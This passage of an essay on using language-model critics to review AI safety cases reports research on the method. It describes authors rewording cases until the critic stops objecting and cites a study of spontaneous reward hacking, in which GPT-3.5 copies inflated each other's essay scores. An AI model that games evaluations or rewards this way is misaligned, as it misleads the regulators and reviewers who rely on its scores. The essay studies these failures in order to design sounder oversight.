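1. On first reading, the critic is silent about 84 cases, of which 4 are flawed (about 5%).
2. The authors of the 16 flagged cases fix the flaw in 8 and reword the other 8 until the objection disappears.
3. The critic is now silent about all 100 cases, of which 12 are flawed (12%).

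The revisions removed eight fatal flaws, so using the critic was worthwhile. But a lack of objections from the critic no longer distinguishes good cases from bad ones, and a regulator who still assumes a 5% risk would be badly wrong.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised student essays using feedback from another copy of itself. The second copy's scores rose well above human graders' scores, which fell in the last round. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. It also largely disappeared when the two copies saw different amounts of the earlier exchange, and a separate judge that saw each essay in isolation scored much as people did. A developer could therefore give the final draft to a critic that has not seen earlier versions, preferably one the authors have never used.

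Rewriting can still raise the scores that newer models give. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that one automated rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points, which they attribute to changes in style. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, reply that the instructions for that rewrite did not rule out changes in substance. In their own experiment, up to ten rounds of automated edits raised the scores of 36% of 984 papers. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), average scores rose from 59% to 76%. The first round of feedback produced 13 of those 17 points, so later rounds added little even on the graders' own scale.

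Revising a safety case to raise a model's score may also make it less candid. Li and colleagues found that model reviewers scored papers about risks and limitations 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers about new methods, even when human reviewers had rated the two equally. An author who follows the scores might tone down the limitations section, which is often the part that teaches a regulator the most.

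### Paperwork and understanding

Despite these problems, there is a good case for using model critics. Few people can review a safety case well, and reviewing Google DeepMind's took six people three months. People and models also miss different things. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, AI tools flagged 24 brain haemorrhages that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of them, but only the AI tools found the other eight. The engineers who tried Viger's tool likewise found some defeaters that the model missed, and vice versa.

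Whether a critic helps depends partly on what work it replaces. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, gives two reasons why safety cases take so much effort. One is the need to understand how the system could fail, and British nuclear regulation treats a safety case as a way for the operator to demonstrate that understanding. The other is the need to manage long, complicated documents. Automating the document work saves time, but if the thinking is automated too, the result could be a good document written by people who do not understand the system.

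Translating claims into formal logic can look like clerical work, but when Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 real claims, the model lost or altered the meaning of 36 (13%). For example, it dropped the words "necessary to support safe operations" from one claim. Bloomfield also suggests that a claim which is hard to translate may need attention, but an engineer who leaves the translation to a model may never notice the difficulty.

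Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to claims from a project report. The models found the general class that contained the defeater he considered most important, but not the defeater itself. He thinks using a model to look for defeaters can build understanding, but warns that it can also reduce scrutiny, displace thinking and swamp the key issues.

To guess how many defeaters both models had missed, Bloomfield borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They tag one catch, release it, and see how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If two lists contain *n₁* and *n₂* defeaters and share *m*, the estimated total is

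*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Lists of around 40 items gave an estimated total of about 70. Bloomfield does not consider the figure meaningful, and it is probably too low, because models with similar training produce lists that overlap more than those of independent searchers would. But the method is a reminder to reviewers that a long list can still be far from complete.

Relying on automated critics could also make people worse at reviewing. Some developers in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) argue that careful reviewing teaches people to notice subtle bugs, so shallower reviews now would leave them less able to review later. In *Level Up!*, 46% of the developers surveyed worried about over-reliance, and it was the only one of their most severe challenges that they had no helpful strategy for. These are opinions, but they are relevant to Graydon and Lehman's doubts about how well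 people can supervise a model.

### Four working arrangements

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews first, then a model | The person's search is independent | It saves little or no time |
| A model reviews first, then a person | The person has a starting point | The person looks only where the model pointed |
| The model works through a checklist | Its silence has a clear meaning | Nobody checks what the list leaves out |
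| The model alone decides which cases people see | It saves the most time | Nobody catches what the model misses |

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the model's comments only after they have submitted their own. Their experiment did not test this, but Karraz and Shahin cite evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they must commit to a judgement first. Karraz and Shahin object that such a rule does nothing when the AI flags nothing, but in their example a radiologist has to record an independent view only of scans that the AI has flagged. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring reviewers to list the weakest premises of every safety case before they see the model's review. Reviewers might still search less hard if they know that a model will check their work.

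Starting from a model's critique may also make reviewers' judgments more alike. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who started from the same AI critique gave a paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If the reviewer who gave a 3 had seen a serious flaw, the shared critique may have hidden it.

With a checklist, the model has to answer specific questions, such as which claims depend on each sensor. If it finds no problem with an item, it records that, so readers can tell the item was checked rather than skipped. People remain responsible for the list and for judging how much each problem matters. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they call this finding exploratory, and nobody has tested it on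 safety cases.

Using the model to screen people's objections is riskier. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues had a model judge criticisms of research papers, it wrongly rejected 41 correct ones, 29 of them from people. It dismissed one of these partly because of its informal wording. A regulator who used a filter like this could miss a good objection from an engineer who writes badly.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* shows what can happen when a model alone decides which cases people review. It examines an AI that would remove low-risk mammograms from radiologists' workload. The AI would have ruled out 223 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 141. It would have given radiologists a second chance to find 66 others they had missed. Even if they then found 70% of those, the arrangement would miss 95 more cancers than before.

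Hospitals can measure such losses because missed cancers usually show up later, but a fatal flaw in a safety case may stay hidden until an accident. A regulator who uses a model to choose which cases need human review could estimate the miss rate by having experts review a random sample of the cases the model passed, without telling them that it had passed them.
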